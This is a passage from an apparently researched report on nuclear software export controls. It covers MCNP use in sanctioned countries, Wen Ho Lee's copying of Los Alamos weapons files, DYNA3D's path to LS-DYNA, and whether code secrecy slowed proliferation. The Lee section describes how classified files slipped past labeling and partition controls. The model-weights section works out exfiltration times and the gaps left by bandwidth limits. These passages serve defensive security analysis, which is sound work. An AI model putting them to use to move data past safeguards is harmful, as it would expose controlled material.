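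Commerce was lenient toward foreign staff when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It excluded certain deemed exports, so US companies need no license to release the related technology and source code to Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic started from the opposite position. Leniency at Commerce would not help with Part 810 data or Restricted Data, which the Energy Department controls.

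The hardest case is a model already in service. If the government ruled that its weights contained Restricted Data, the developer would have to bar every foreign employee and every American without a clearance from the systems holding the weights. Few commercial developers are likely to have enough cleared engineers to keep a large service running, so the company might have to shut the model down.

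## Unauthorized copies of controlled codes

Licenses, citizenship checks and clearances determine who may receive a code but provide little information about where copies go afterwards. The public evidence of this comes mostly from scientific papers by scientists in countries that cannot order MCNP, a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage, and the prosecution of the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee.

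### MCNP results from Iran and Syria

RSICC has to follow US sanctions as well as Part 810, and Valentine names Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as examples of sanctioned countries. Scientists in at least two of them have nevertheless published MCNP results. At a meeting of Iranian nuclear physicists in February 2002, A. A. Salehi, N. Vosoughi and a colleague presented equations for calculating how neutrons spread through a cylinder, and checked them against MCNP-4B, a version from 1997. The Federation of American Scientists lists the talk in its bibliography *Iranian Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. In 2009 two Syrian researchers, K. Khattab and I. Sulieman, published MCNP-4C neutron calculations for their country's small research reactor.

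A check like the Iranian one is good evidence that somebody ran the code, because the authors needed results for their own cylinder. The same bibliography lists an Iranian overview of RELAP5, a reactor code from a family also controlled under Part 810. The overview is much weaker evidence of use, since anyone can write one from published descriptions.

Neither MCNP paper is evidence of weapons work. The Iranian authors treated all neutrons as having the same energy, as in the slab example, which suits a test of a numerical method but not the design of a real device. Published papers can reveal skills that matter for weapons, and the Critical Threats Project (2015), part of a Washington think tank, used Iranian papers and advertised industrial capabilities to argue that Iran's progress toward a warhead deserved more concern. Such an argument depends on what the authors calculated, and a mention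 of MCNP adds little because the code has so many civilian uses.

The papers also do not show how the authors got the code, and some possible routes are lawful. According to *About MCNP5*, a Los Alamos web page from the mid-2000s, the Nuclear Energy Agency in Paris distributed the code outside the United States. The agency belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly US allies, and it is unclear whether the agency ever supplied Iran or Syria. A co-author abroad could have run the calculation under a valid license, although the 2002 talk lists only Iranian names.

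Oak Ridge is unlikely to have lawfully sent a copy directly to Tehran, because the United States banned most trade with Iran in 1995, two years before MCNP-4B came out. Someone may have brought a copy home after studying abroad. Valentine says that RSICC's licenses have always tied a copy to one organization, place and purpose, though only implicitly before February 2015. A student who took a copy home in the 1990s may therefore have broken a condition that the license did not state.

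The version number gives the earliest possible date for a copy, which helps to narrow down how a group obtained it. Someone could have obtained MCNP-4B at any time after 1997, when the rules were looser in practice. If a group in a sanctioned country published results from MCNP 6.2, which dates from 2018, the likely explanations would be a partner abroad, special permission or an unauthorized copy.

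The government has also tried to withdraw material that was already public. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, an export control office required Los Alamos National Laboratory to take the MCNP manual off all public websites. Anyone who had saved the manual still had it, and Los Alamos now publishes it openly again, so the removal mainly inconvenienced new users for some years.

### What papers from North Korea and China can show

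Researchers have counted North Korea's scientific papers by subject and co-author, but not by the software used. *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (Pollack and LaFoy, 2018) examines papers that North Koreans wrote with foreigners. NPR reported that the analysis covered 1,304 papers, of which 913 had Chinese co-authors, and that about half might have direct or indirect military applications. The researchers considered about 100 "of concern", meaning they needed a closer look.

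Counting MCNP papers by North Koreans would not show how many copies of the code are in North Korea, because a Chinese partner could have run it in Beijing. A lack of papers would also prove little. 38 North's *North Korea's Science and Technology Journals* (2022) reports that Kim Il Sung University closed its natural science journal at the end of 2017 and replaced it with journals for six subjects. None was for atomic science, which had been a major part of the old journal. That research may have stopped, moved elsewhere or become secret.

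Chinese papers are no easier to interpret, because many Chinese users have received American nuclear software lawfully. *Knowledge Management* (Valentine, about 2016) lists China among the countries with the most RSICC customers outside the United States. China also has its own Monte Carlo code, RMC, from Tsinghua University, which does not distribute it publicly, according to *PyNMC* (2026), a paper on open-source software for measuring plutonium and other nuclear material by counting neutrons. *PyNMC* says the software was written partly because a variant of MCNP commonly used for this work is export-controlled, which hinders the transparent and reproducible simulations that arms control needs.

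Neither Los Alamos nor RSICC seems to have published an estimate of how many copies of MCNP exist outside its licenses. Valentine acknowledges in the 2016 paper that codes the government considers sensitive carry a greater risk of diversion, and presents RSICC's closed server as a way to reduce it, though the server has no effect on copies that left earlier.

Old copies become less accurate relative to new ones. *Sample records for method mcnp4c code*, a page from a US government science portal, includes the abstract of a study that compared three versions by simulating small radioactive sources that doctors place inside tumors. For two low-energy sources, the oldest version, MCNP4C, differed from the newer ones by up to 22% and 28% at some distances. For two higher-energy sources, the versions agreed to within about 1%. Someone with an old copy would get wrong answers on some problems and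 good ones on others, without necessarily knowing which.

### The codes that the Cox Committee named

In May 1999 a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a report on Chinese espionage. The committee said that China had stolen design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. It also said that China "may have" acquired classified weapons codes, but gave no evidence that it had. Citing the Energy Department, the committee said that China had acquired some American codes, including MCNPT, DOT3.5 and NJOYC.

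Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, answered the nuclear claims in an assessment that Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published that December. He wrote that the three codes were "open reactor engineering codes available worldwide". Two of the names support this, since MCNPT looks like MCNP with a trademark sign turned into a T, and NJOYC looks like NJOY with a copyright sign turned into a C. NJOY is a Los Alamos program that prepares nuclear data for codes such as MCNP.

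Panofsky was right that these were not secret weapons codes, but "open" overstates how easy MCNP was to get, since even then it required a request and a license. The committee put the three codes in a chapter on the theft of warhead secrets, where readers could easily mistake them for weapons codes. The Project on Defense Alternatives, which collected documents from the dispute, lists a reply to Panofsky by Nicholas Rostow of Cox's office.

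The claim about classified codes remained unproven. The committee reasoned that China had conducted only 45 nuclear tests and would therefore want American design codes, which contain the results of many more. This reasoning suggests a plausible motive but is not evidence of theft.

The committee had better grounds for its warning about computer security. It was concerned that the laboratories had no procedures to prevent or detect the movement of classified codes into the unclassified parts of their computer systems. Lee had been moving files this way since 1993.

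### The files Wen Ho Lee copied

Lee had a Q clearance and worked in X Division, which designed thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos. The laboratory divided its computers into a secure partition, for people with that clearance, and an open partition, for unclassified work. Both used the same file system. Scientists often ran unclassified problems on the secure partition's faster machines and then moved the results back, so the system had to allow transfers from the secure partition to the open one.

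The most detailed account of what Lee did comes from the prosecution. In *Statement for the Record*, Reno and Freeh (2000), then attorney general and director of the FBI, defended the case before two Senate committees. They said that Lee saved classified files under an unclassified label, used the transfer machine to move them to the open partition, and stored them in a directory that anyone with his password could reach over the internet. The indictment covered 19 such files, each a bundle of many smaller ones.

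In 1993 and 1994, X Division scientists could not attach tape drives to their own computers, so Lee used a colleague's machine in another division to copy the files onto nine tapes. By 1997 the laboratory allowed tape drives on secure computers, and he made a tenth tape directly from his own. The copying took nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days. The files were equivalent to 400,000 pages.

The files included all three parts of a weapons code:

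| Part | What Lee copied, according to Reno and Freeh |
|---|---|
| Solver | Source codes that simulate weapons and compare the results with tests, some of them in versions for both supercomputers and ordinary machines |
| Data library | Data from nuclear tests, yield calculations and the properties of weapon materials |
| Input deck | The exact dimensions and geometry of US weapons, from early designs to modern warheads |

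Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000) reports an FBI agent's testimony that seven tapes held source code and two held the data files needed to run it. The 1997 tape held the most recent test data, which would have made the earlier tapes considerably more useful. According to Reno and Freeh, the complete set had previously existed only on the secure systems at Los Alamos and at one other laboratory.

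Whether these files were classified when Lee copied them depends on whether "classified" refers to the information itself or to a reviewer's ruling on it. Reno and Freeh told the senators that all the information was Secret or Confidential Restricted Data. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes it as "not classified at the time". Much of it carried the PARD label, so no reviewer had yet ruled on it.

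The paper documents are better evidence of what Lee knew. Investigators found three classified documents in his office without their classification markings. Somebody had covered the stamp on one while photocopying it, cut the markings off the pages of another, and deleted them from the third by computer before printing it.

Scientists disagreed sharply about how sensitive the files were. Stephen Younger, a senior Los Alamos weapons official, testified that the codes, data and input files could "in the wrong hands, change the global strategic balance" if somebody knew how to use them. Panofsky thought outsiders would find the codes hard to interpret, because they contained many numbers that designers had adjusted to fit particular weapons. Lee's own experts argued that much of the material was already public, but conceded they had not reviewed the tapes.

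Both sides could be partly right, because Younger was describing the whole set in expert hands and Panofsky was describing what a foreign laboratory could do with unfamiliar programs. Panofsky's argument applies much less to the input decks, which describe actual warheads and need little interpretation.

### What the government proved

The FBI first focused on Lee because of a suspected leak about the W-88, a submarine missile warhead. In 1996 an Energy Department inquiry into the leak named him as the person with the opportunity, means and motive. By December 1998 the FBI still could not confirm that he was responsible, and Reno and Freeh conceded that it should have checked the department's conclusion independently. Agents found the evidence of copying only when they searched his office in March 1999.

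In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some counts required proof that he intended to injure the United States or help another country, but none charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial, and on September 13, 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. The judge apologized to him for the way the government had treated him.

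Reno and Freeh told the Senate that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee gave secrets to a foreign government. They relied on circumstantial evidence of intent, including the effort and secrecy involved in the copying, the inclusion of files he did not need for his job, and signs that he was looking for work overseas. This evidence shows that the copying was deliberate, but it is also consistent with wanting a private archive of his work. Lee later said he had made the tapes as backups.

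The prosecution's case had also weakened. The FBI's lead agent had corrected part of his earlier testimony, and a ruling by the judge would have forced prosecutors to reveal weapons secrets at trial. Prosecutors could face the same risk of disclosure if somebody stole the weights of a model trained on Restricted Data, because they might have to show a court what the model could reveal to prove that the weights were dangerous.

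Reno and Freeh said they had accepted the plea mainly to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. Just before the hearing, Lee disclosed that he had made copies, so there might have been 14 or more tapes. By then the government had interviewed over 1,000 people and examined more than a million computer files without learning of the copies. Lee said he had thrown the tapes away, and the FBI searched the county landfill without finding them.

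### Theft and recall of model weights

Lee was a cleared employee who used his own password, and the most likely routes for MCNP to Iran also start with someone who held the code lawfully. An AI company should therefore worry about its own staff at least as much as about hackers. But these cases probably exaggerate the share of insiders, because a successful hacker may leave no court case or published paper.

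The laboratory's computers recorded every transfer under Lee's identification number. Investigators used the records in 1999 to reconstruct what he had done, but nobody had acted on them in the previous five or six years. The file system also accepted the label he typed. After Los Alamos removed his access in December 1998, he asked the computer help desk to restore his account, and the staff did so because nobody had told them why it was blocked. He then deleted files from it.

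An AI developer can avoid some of these mistakes by checking the files themselves instead of their labels. This should be easier for weights than for weapons data, because the developer knows exactly which few files it needs to protect. An employee could still disguise a copy by encrypting it or splitting it into pieces.

Someone stealing model weights would need to take less than Lee did. His tapes were dangerous mainly as a set, and Younger's warning assumed an expert user. A model's weights are a complete set in one file, and the model can help its user work out what question to ask. The thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, which for a large model means renting or buying several specialized chips.

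The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard that Lee had taken hundreds of megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, over a thousand times as much. If the developer allows only 50 kilobytes a second to leave the computers that hold the weights, copying the whole file would take about 231 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, which usually makes a model only somewhat worse, could copy them in about 58 days.

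A limit on transfer speed alone could miss a slow theft. Spread over the 70 days that Lee used, a terabyte needs only about 165 kilobytes a second, roughly as much as a video call. The developer would have to track the total amount of data that leaves and where it goes. These measures don't help against somebody who can plug in a drive. Copying a terabyte to a pocket-sized drive takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second.

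Developers have adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and required a second person to approve access to them. The company aimed these protections mainly at criminals and other groups without a state's resources. It did not claim they would stop the most capable governments or a sophisticated employee who already had access to systems that process the weights, as Lee had to the weapons codes.

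A year earlier the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It concluded that developers could not yet reach the highest level and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them. Before Lee made his tapes, the full set of Los Alamos design files existed in only two places, so keeping few copies is not enough if one authorized person can make another.

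Nobody can reliably recall a copy once it is out. RSICC can ask registered users to destroy their software, but it cannot reach anyone they passed it to, and the FBI could not account for tapes made by a man it had in custody. A company whose weights are stolen can change its passwords, repair the weakness and release a better model. The stolen model will not receive later corrections, but it will still answer questions about weapons as well as it did when it was stolen.

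## How the DYNA3D code became the commercial product LS-DYNA

In 1978 Livermore released the source code of DYNA3D, which an engineer there had written to study a nuclear bomb hitting the ground. Carmakers now simulate crashes with LS-DYNA, a commercial program developed from DYNA3D.

### A bomb that had to survive its landing

In the mid-1970s Livermore was developing a bomb for release at low altitude. It would hit the ground at about 40 meters a second, and the engineers needed to know how its structure would respond. According to David Benson's *The History of LS-DYNA* (2007), two-dimensional programs were inadequate and no three-dimensional software for impacts was available. A three-dimensional program called HEMP3D was under development, but it accepted only regular grids, which suit few real structures.

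John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer who had taken a single programming class, wrote DYNA3D by himself. The first version had about 5,000 lines, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024). Its manual was published in August 1976. The government cancelled the bomb the code was written for, but Hallquist kept working on the program. After someone in France requested the source code in 1978, Livermore put DYNA3D in the public domain without restrictions.

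A notice in Hallquist's *Preliminary User's Manuals for DYNA3D and DYNAP* (1979) describes the manual as intended mainly for "internal or limited external distribution". This was probably a standard notice for informal reports, because the laboratory did send the code to people who asked. By 1988 it had mailed out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs.

### What DYNA3D computes

DYNA3D divides a structure into small pieces called elements, joined at their corners, and advances time in tiny steps. At each step it calculates the force on every corner, divides by the mass there to get the acceleration, and updates the speed and then the position.

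A car modeled as a single element shows the method. Suppose it weighs 1,000 kg and hits a wall at 15 meters per second (54 km/h). Its front resists like a spring, with a force of one million newtons per meter of crush. The table uses time steps of a hundredth of a second.

| Time (s) | Crush (m) | Force (N) | New speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.150 | 150,000 | 13.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.285 | 285,000 | 10.7 |
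| 0.03 | 0.392 | 392,000 | 6.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.459 | 459,000 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.480 | 480,000 | −2.7 |

The front crushes by about 48 cm before the car bounces back. The exact answer for a spring is 47.4 cm, so five steps of simple arithmetic come within about 1%. Unlike a spring, sheet metal stays crumpled, so a real code also needs formulas for how each material bends and tears.

DYNA3D's method needs far more time steps than other methods because it becomes unstable unless each step is shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. Sound crosses 5 mm of steel in about a millionth of a second, so a frontal crash lasting around 80 milliseconds takes about 80,000 steps. Other methods can take longer steps but must solve a large set of equations at each one, which takes too much computation when a problem needs thousands of steps.

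Crumpling metal also folds onto itself, and the program has to detect this contact, or the simulated surfaces would pass through each other. Benson, who joined Hallquist in 1984 as the second member of the team, lists a method for detecting it among the additions that made car crashes practical to simulate.

### Why this code could leave

DYNA3D models structures and could not calculate a chain reaction or a yield, so Livermore had no nuclear test results to tune it against. A bomb's dimensions would have been in the input files, which the laboratory did not need to release with the code.

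The decision depended more on what the program was for than on its equations, as with the Energy Department's list of the 1990s. DYNA3D borrowed techniques from hydrodynamics codes such as HEMP, and the two methods do identical arithmetic for one simple kind of element. The 1979 version even included material data for explosives. Yet Benson wrote in the newsletter of FEA Information (2001) that DYNA3D was distributed freely, "as engineering codes" were, while most hydrodynamics codes from the defense laboratories were unavailable outside the department.

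That list also classified the link between a particular unclassified code and weapon design, yet Livermore openly describes DYNA3D's origin. Livermore presumably regards a casing's behavior on landing as ordinary structural engineering.

The code's value turned out to be mostly civilian, but this can't have been the reason for releasing it, because the first simulation of a whole car with DYNA3D dates from 1986, eight years after the release. Livermore had its own reason to care about crashes, since Netlib's 1990s catalog entry *DYNA3D* lists shipping containers for hazardous materials among the code's applications.

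### Companies build on the public version

In 1979 Hallquist released a version rewritten for the Cray-1 supercomputer, where it ran about ten times as fast as on the laboratory's earlier machine. It attracted users in Japan and Europe, and several companies asked permission to sell products based on it. A laboratory lawyer always granted permission in writing, although none was needed because the program was in the public domain. Two companies went ahead. Benson does not name them, but one was probably ESI, a French firm that once dominated the car-crash simulation market, according to Schnitger Corporation's *Quickie* (2019).

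The Japanese computer maker Fujitsu adapted DYNA3D to its own machines. An Energy Department catalog lists that version as *DYNA3D. Explicit 3-d Hydrodynamic FEM Program* (1989), so at least one foreign adaptation came back to the United States.

Hallquist built the most successful business. In the 1980s the Energy Department encouraged its laboratories' staff to advise industry, and by 1988 he had consulted for about 60 companies and organizations. He probably founded his own company, Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC), in 1987 and left Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later to run it full time. The laboratory's *Fifteen scientists, engineers to be inducted into LLNL entrepreneurs hall of fame* (2012) gives 1987 as the founding year, as does *How it all began* by DYNAmore, the German firm whose founders began selling LS-DYNA that year. Benson, however, writes that Hallquist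 left the laboratory at the beginning of 1989 to start LSTC.

LSTC's customers soon ran much larger simulations. The 1986 car had 3,439 elements, and by 2005 a typical model had 1 to 1.5 million. Simulation was in demand because it could replace expensive crash tests. According to Benson's 1999 figures for the Mondeo, Ford crashed 150 prototypes over five years at about $250,000 each. Replacing 30% of them with simulation would save nine cars, or about $2.25 million, a year.

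Estimates for the whole economy are much less reliable. Livermore's 2012 account cites a Council on Competitiveness study, which found that DYNA3D and similar programs save US industry about $14 billion a year, mainly by reducing crash tests. That would pay for 56,000 prototypes a year at the Mondeo's price, so either the study counted much more than avoided crashes or the figure is far too high. The Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* notes that official safety ratings still require crash-testing real cars.

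### What Livermore kept

After Hallquist left, Livermore stopped putting new versions of DYNA3D in the public domain. Benson, who is not a neutral witness because he went on advising LSTC, does not give the reason. He does say that the department stopped encouraging staff to consult, that managers became slower to approve outside work, and that Livermore engineers could no longer advise LSTC because of possible conflicts of interest. The laboratory may have wanted something in return for further improvements, now that a competitor was selling a version of its program. Secrecy does not seem to have been the motive.

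By 1992 Livermore was working with selected partners instead. *Computational mechanics*, a laboratory report for that year, credits a "broad collaborators program" with making the codes famous and describes joint work with industry on casting, metal forming and car crashes. In 1994 the Federal Laboratory Consortium gave Livermore a technology transfer award for its *Transfer of the DYNA3D structural analysis code*.

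The Energy Department's software catalog lists a later version, DYNA3D2000, which the department released in January 2001 with the source code on a CD. The entry, Lin's *Explicit 3-D Hydrodynamic FEM Program* (2000), is marked "COPY/UNL", which probably means that the program was copyrighted but available to anyone who applied.

Livermore's own development of DYNA3D turned back toward weapons. The weapons engineering program partly funded ParaDyn, a version that Livermore's engineers wrote to split a problem among many processors. *Status of ParaDyn* (Goudreau, Hoover and colleagues, 1996) reported that car crashes had been a major emphasis for a few years, but that attention was returning to nuclear weapon safety and the effects of conventional weapons. One reason may have been that crash simulations gained less from extra processors, which had to keep exchanging information about which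 surfaces were touching. By comparison, a model of buried explosive charges ran 3.4 times as fast on four times as many processors.

The laboratory's DYNA3D team grew from one developer to between four and six in the late 1990s, according to Lin, Zywicz and Raboin's *DYNA3D Code Practices and Developments* (2000). Its leader, Peter Raboin, said that if others solved the same problems faster and better, "we might as well close up the shop", as quoted in *New codes with ParaDyn*, an article that ali.asgari.tabari posted on an engineering website. The laboratory still maintained the code in 2021, when Zywicz and Hathaway of its Defense Technologies Engineering Division described the code's tests in *Implementation of Plot File Testing in the DYNA3D/ParaDyn Software Quality Assurance Suite*.

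Livermore took a middle course with ALE3D, another of its simulation codes. It offers a special version to US companies and academics and requires a current license, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Proprietary Software*.

### The sale to Ansys and today's export rules

Ansys, an American maker of engineering software, announced in September 2019 that it would buy LSTC for $775 million, 60% in cash and the rest in shares. It announced on November 6 that it had completed the purchase, and later reported a price of about $777.8 million in a filing with US securities regulators. Ansys expected the purchase to add $60 to $65 million to its 2020 revenue, so it paid about twelve times expected annual sales for a business that had started from a free program. Ansys became part of Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, in July 2025.

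LS-DYNA falls under the least restrictive category of the Commerce Department's export rules, the EAR. Ansys states that all its products, apart from a list of exceptions, are EAR99, the label for items that the EAR cover but the control list does not name. LS-DYNA is not among the exceptions, so it can be exported to most countries without a license. Underwater Shock Analysis, a separate Ansys military program that can work with LS-DYNA, is an exception. It falls under ITAR and needs a State Department license for export.

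Ansys adds restrictions by contract. Customers may not use its software to develop or produce nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional weapons or missiles. They also may not pass it to restricted persons or to territories that include Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and occupied parts of Ukraine. Under a separate program, Qualified Buyer Only, customers from certain countries cannot get some products. In its *Export Control Regulations* (2026), CADFEM, a German partner of Ansys, applies US re-export law even to training courses on Ansys products and asks participants to confirm their details.

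These checks are much looser than RSICC's for MCNP, because Ansys screens its own customers and the government does not review each request. They also do less to stop a determined user, because Altair, a competitor, has published an open-source version of its crash program Radioss that can read LS-DYNA input decks. An engineer whom Ansys turns away could run the same model in Radioss.

### The case for and against the release

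Supporters of openness can point to a large civilian industry that Livermore could not have built alone. Companies used DYNA3D for beer cans and jet engines, which Livermore's engineers would not have written software for on a weapons budget. According to the 1990s catalog entry, over 400 US companies used the program. Benson also credits two professors, Ted Belytschko and Thomas Hughes, with major advances in the formulas for elements, which Hallquist added to the program. Users who tried it on new problems told the program's two developers directly what they needed.

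The laboratory could reuse what industry added to DYNA3D mainly before 1989. LSTC kept its improvements to itself, and Livermore's staff could not consult for the company. The laboratory could buy LS-DYNA like anyone else, but it had to pay for a parallel version of its own code.

Critics can answer that Livermore lost control of everything developed from the code. MCNP's license covers modified versions, but DYNA3D was in the public domain and had no license to enforce. LSTC started with about 50,000 lines of code and had nearly two million by 2001. By 2007 it was working on adding fluids and radiation transport. The radiation work may have meant heat radiation in industrial problems, but Livermore had no say in it either way. The laboratory also could not have kept the code from a country it distrusted, because anyone with one of the 600 tapes could copy it.

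For DYNA3D, the case for release is stronger than the case against it. A structural program can help a weapons engineer check that a casing survives a shock, but it gives no information about the nuclear parts, and other groups could have written one from published methods. The same argument would not support releasing a design code, whose source may contain results from nuclear tests. The critics are right that Livermore could not change the terms for a version it had already released, although it could choose what to release in 1978 and stop releasing new versions in 1989. The same limit applies to any program.

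### What may flow back to an AI company

DYNA3D went from a weapons laboratory to industry, whereas AI models go from industry to the laboratory. A company trains a model mostly on public data and delivers the weights, and the laboratory adds classified material. The laboratory then has to decide what its supplier may get back, while Livermore had to decide what to release from its own program.

Fault reports are the easiest thing for a laboratory to send back to a software developer. If a Livermore engineer simulating a warhead found that two surfaces wrongly passed through each other, they could reproduce the error with a plain steel tube and send the developer that input deck. A laboratory could do the same with a language model if the fault also appeared on public text. If the fault appeared only with classified documents, a classification officer would have to clear the report first,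 and the developer might receive only a vague description.

Improvements to model weights are harder to return than improvements to source code. The contact methods that Livermore added to DYNA3D were useful for both bombs and cars, and the source code contained no warhead designs. If a laboratory fine-tuned a commercial model on Restricted Data and the model also became better at ordinary engineering, the company would want that improvement for its other customers, but the weights that hold it might also hold the secrets. The laboratory could instead return its training software, or weights from a separate run on unclassified problems, much as universities publish simulation methods that the weapons laboratories then apply to secret problems.

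Ownership is also reversed with AI models, which laboratories license from companies. Livermore could keep developing DYNA3D after Hallquist left because it had the source code and the engineers who understood it. A laboratory using a licensed model usually has neither the training data nor the means to train a successor, so it depends on the developer for the next version. If the two fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did, the laboratory may have to repeat its classified training on another company's model.

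## Whether secret codes slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Livermore could give DYNA3D away because a structural program offers little help with the nuclear parts of a bomb. The laboratories keep design codes secret because those codes might help another country get nuclear weapons, or better ones. Justifying that secrecy by its results would require evidence that, without it, at least one more state would have acquired a weapon, or one would have done so sooner.

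### When a code could change the date

A weapons program has to produce nuclear material, design a weapon and manufacture it, and some of this work can overlap. If a country needs nine years to make enough plutonium or enriched uranium and four years to design a weapon, and it starts both at once, the design will be ready five years before the material. A stolen code that cut the design work to one year would not help the country produce a bomb any sooner. If the country instead bought its material in the first year, the same code could save it three years.

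To measure the effect, a historian would need to know when each program's designers started, which codes they had, when the fissile material arrived and when the first weapon was ready. Governments keep most of this information secret, and there are few cases to compare. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of how nuclear weapons spread, counts nine countries that acquired them between 1945 and 2000. No public record seems to show that any of the nine built its first weapon with another country's design code. Britain began exchanging weapons information with the United States in 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and nobody has proved that China obtained classified codes.

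The same secrecy rules also covered warhead designs, test results and methods of producing nuclear material, so evidence that secrecy delayed a country's weapons program doesn't show how much of the delay came from keeping the codes secret.

### First weapons and small computers

The United States built its first atomic bombs without anything like a modern design code. *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), a Wisconsin Academy Review article opposing supercomputer exports, cites two Energy Department comparisons. A Cray supercomputer took 20 minutes to calculate the yield of a Manhattan Project design, and a team with 1940s calculators would have needed five years to do what the Cray did in one second. At that rate, the wartime team would have needed about 6,000 years for the same calculation. It relied instead on much rougher estimates and a test in the New Mexico desert.

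Later officials also thought that a first weapon required little computing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cites a June 1998 Energy Department study, which found that a new nuclear state could probably make only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox report on Chinese espionage, describes fast computers as useful but not necessary for designing warheads.

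A personal computer still needs a program, though, and these judgments don't show how hard it is to write one without access to secrets. Livermore tried to find out in the 1960s.

### Livermore's Nth Country Experiment

When France tested a bomb in 1960, it became the fourth nuclear country, and American analysts began to call any that might follow "Nth countries". In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon for an imaginary Nth country. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, published what the government has released about the project.

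The physicists could use only open literature, plus unclassified computing and technical support from the laboratory. They had to communicate in writing with the committee overseeing them, because a committee member's facial expression could have given away a secret. They received Q clearances anyway, since any weapon design they worked out would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created.

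Livermore expected the experiment to take a year. The team completed its first full design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

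This is good evidence that capable people did not need a secret code to design a first weapon, but it has several weaknesses:

- Nobody built or tested the device. The Energy Department has removed the main conclusions and most of the technical content from the released reports, so outsiders can't check whether the design was credible.
- Frank did not think that any three physicists could have done it. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.
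- They had Livermore's computers for their calculations, which few small countries could have matched in the 1960s.
- Their report has a section on "possible security leaks" that they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. The details remain secret, so it is unclear how much the leaks helped.

The team also chose the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The three person-years may therefore overstate the effort a first design requires.

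The report's cost estimates support the view that design was not the main obstacle. The plants for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. The salaries of three physicists would be small by comparison.

The physicists considered their own design credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

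The department still withholds the list of open publications that the team consulted. The list would show a reader which of them are useful, so withholding it is consistent with the rules on classification by compilation.

### Material, management and political choice

The Energy Department's classification office commissioned a study of the same question, which a contractor finished in 1992 after more than 200 interviews. According to the department's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), secrecy can delay the spread of nuclear weapons but can't prevent it. Countries building a first weapon were probably limited mainly by the supply of nuclear material and of certain manufactured parts and metals. The study estimated that export controls on such goods had slowed Pakistan by at least five years. It also found that the main reason weapons had not spread faster was that countries able to build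 them, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, chose not to. These conclusions carry extra weight because the office that commissioned the study had an interest in showing that classification works.

Iraq was then the most recent case. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that it had been enriching uranium by an inefficient Manhattan Project method that the United States had declassified in the 1950s. Kroenig recounts that Iraq had by then tried several other methods and failed. The Department of Energy study estimated that Iraq was within about a year of a nuclear capability and called its progress "largely independent" of American classification policy. The study argued that access to enough classified information might have given Iraq working weapons before the war, but its example was centrifuges for enriching uranium, not design software. Iraq was probably waiting for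 fissile material, so better calculations alone would not have given it a bomb much sooner.

Bad management has held back other programs. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* draws on research by Jacques Hymans, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and others, including the finding that governments built around a single ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they run their programs badly.

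Stolen technology can slow a program down. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow them. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took two years on average. Khan's sales also gave intelligence agencies leads. A stolen design code could similarly slow a country down if it diverted scientists from a cruder program that they understood.

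These studies may understate the difficulty of design, because most failed programs ended before reaching that stage. A country that gives up before it has enriched any uranium leaves no evidence of how long its designers would have taken.

### Advanced weapons

The role of knowledge is easier to see in the step from a first bomb to a hydrogen bomb, because a country that has tested a fission weapon already has nuclear material and a working organization. The dates in the table come from the Department of Energy study.

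| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

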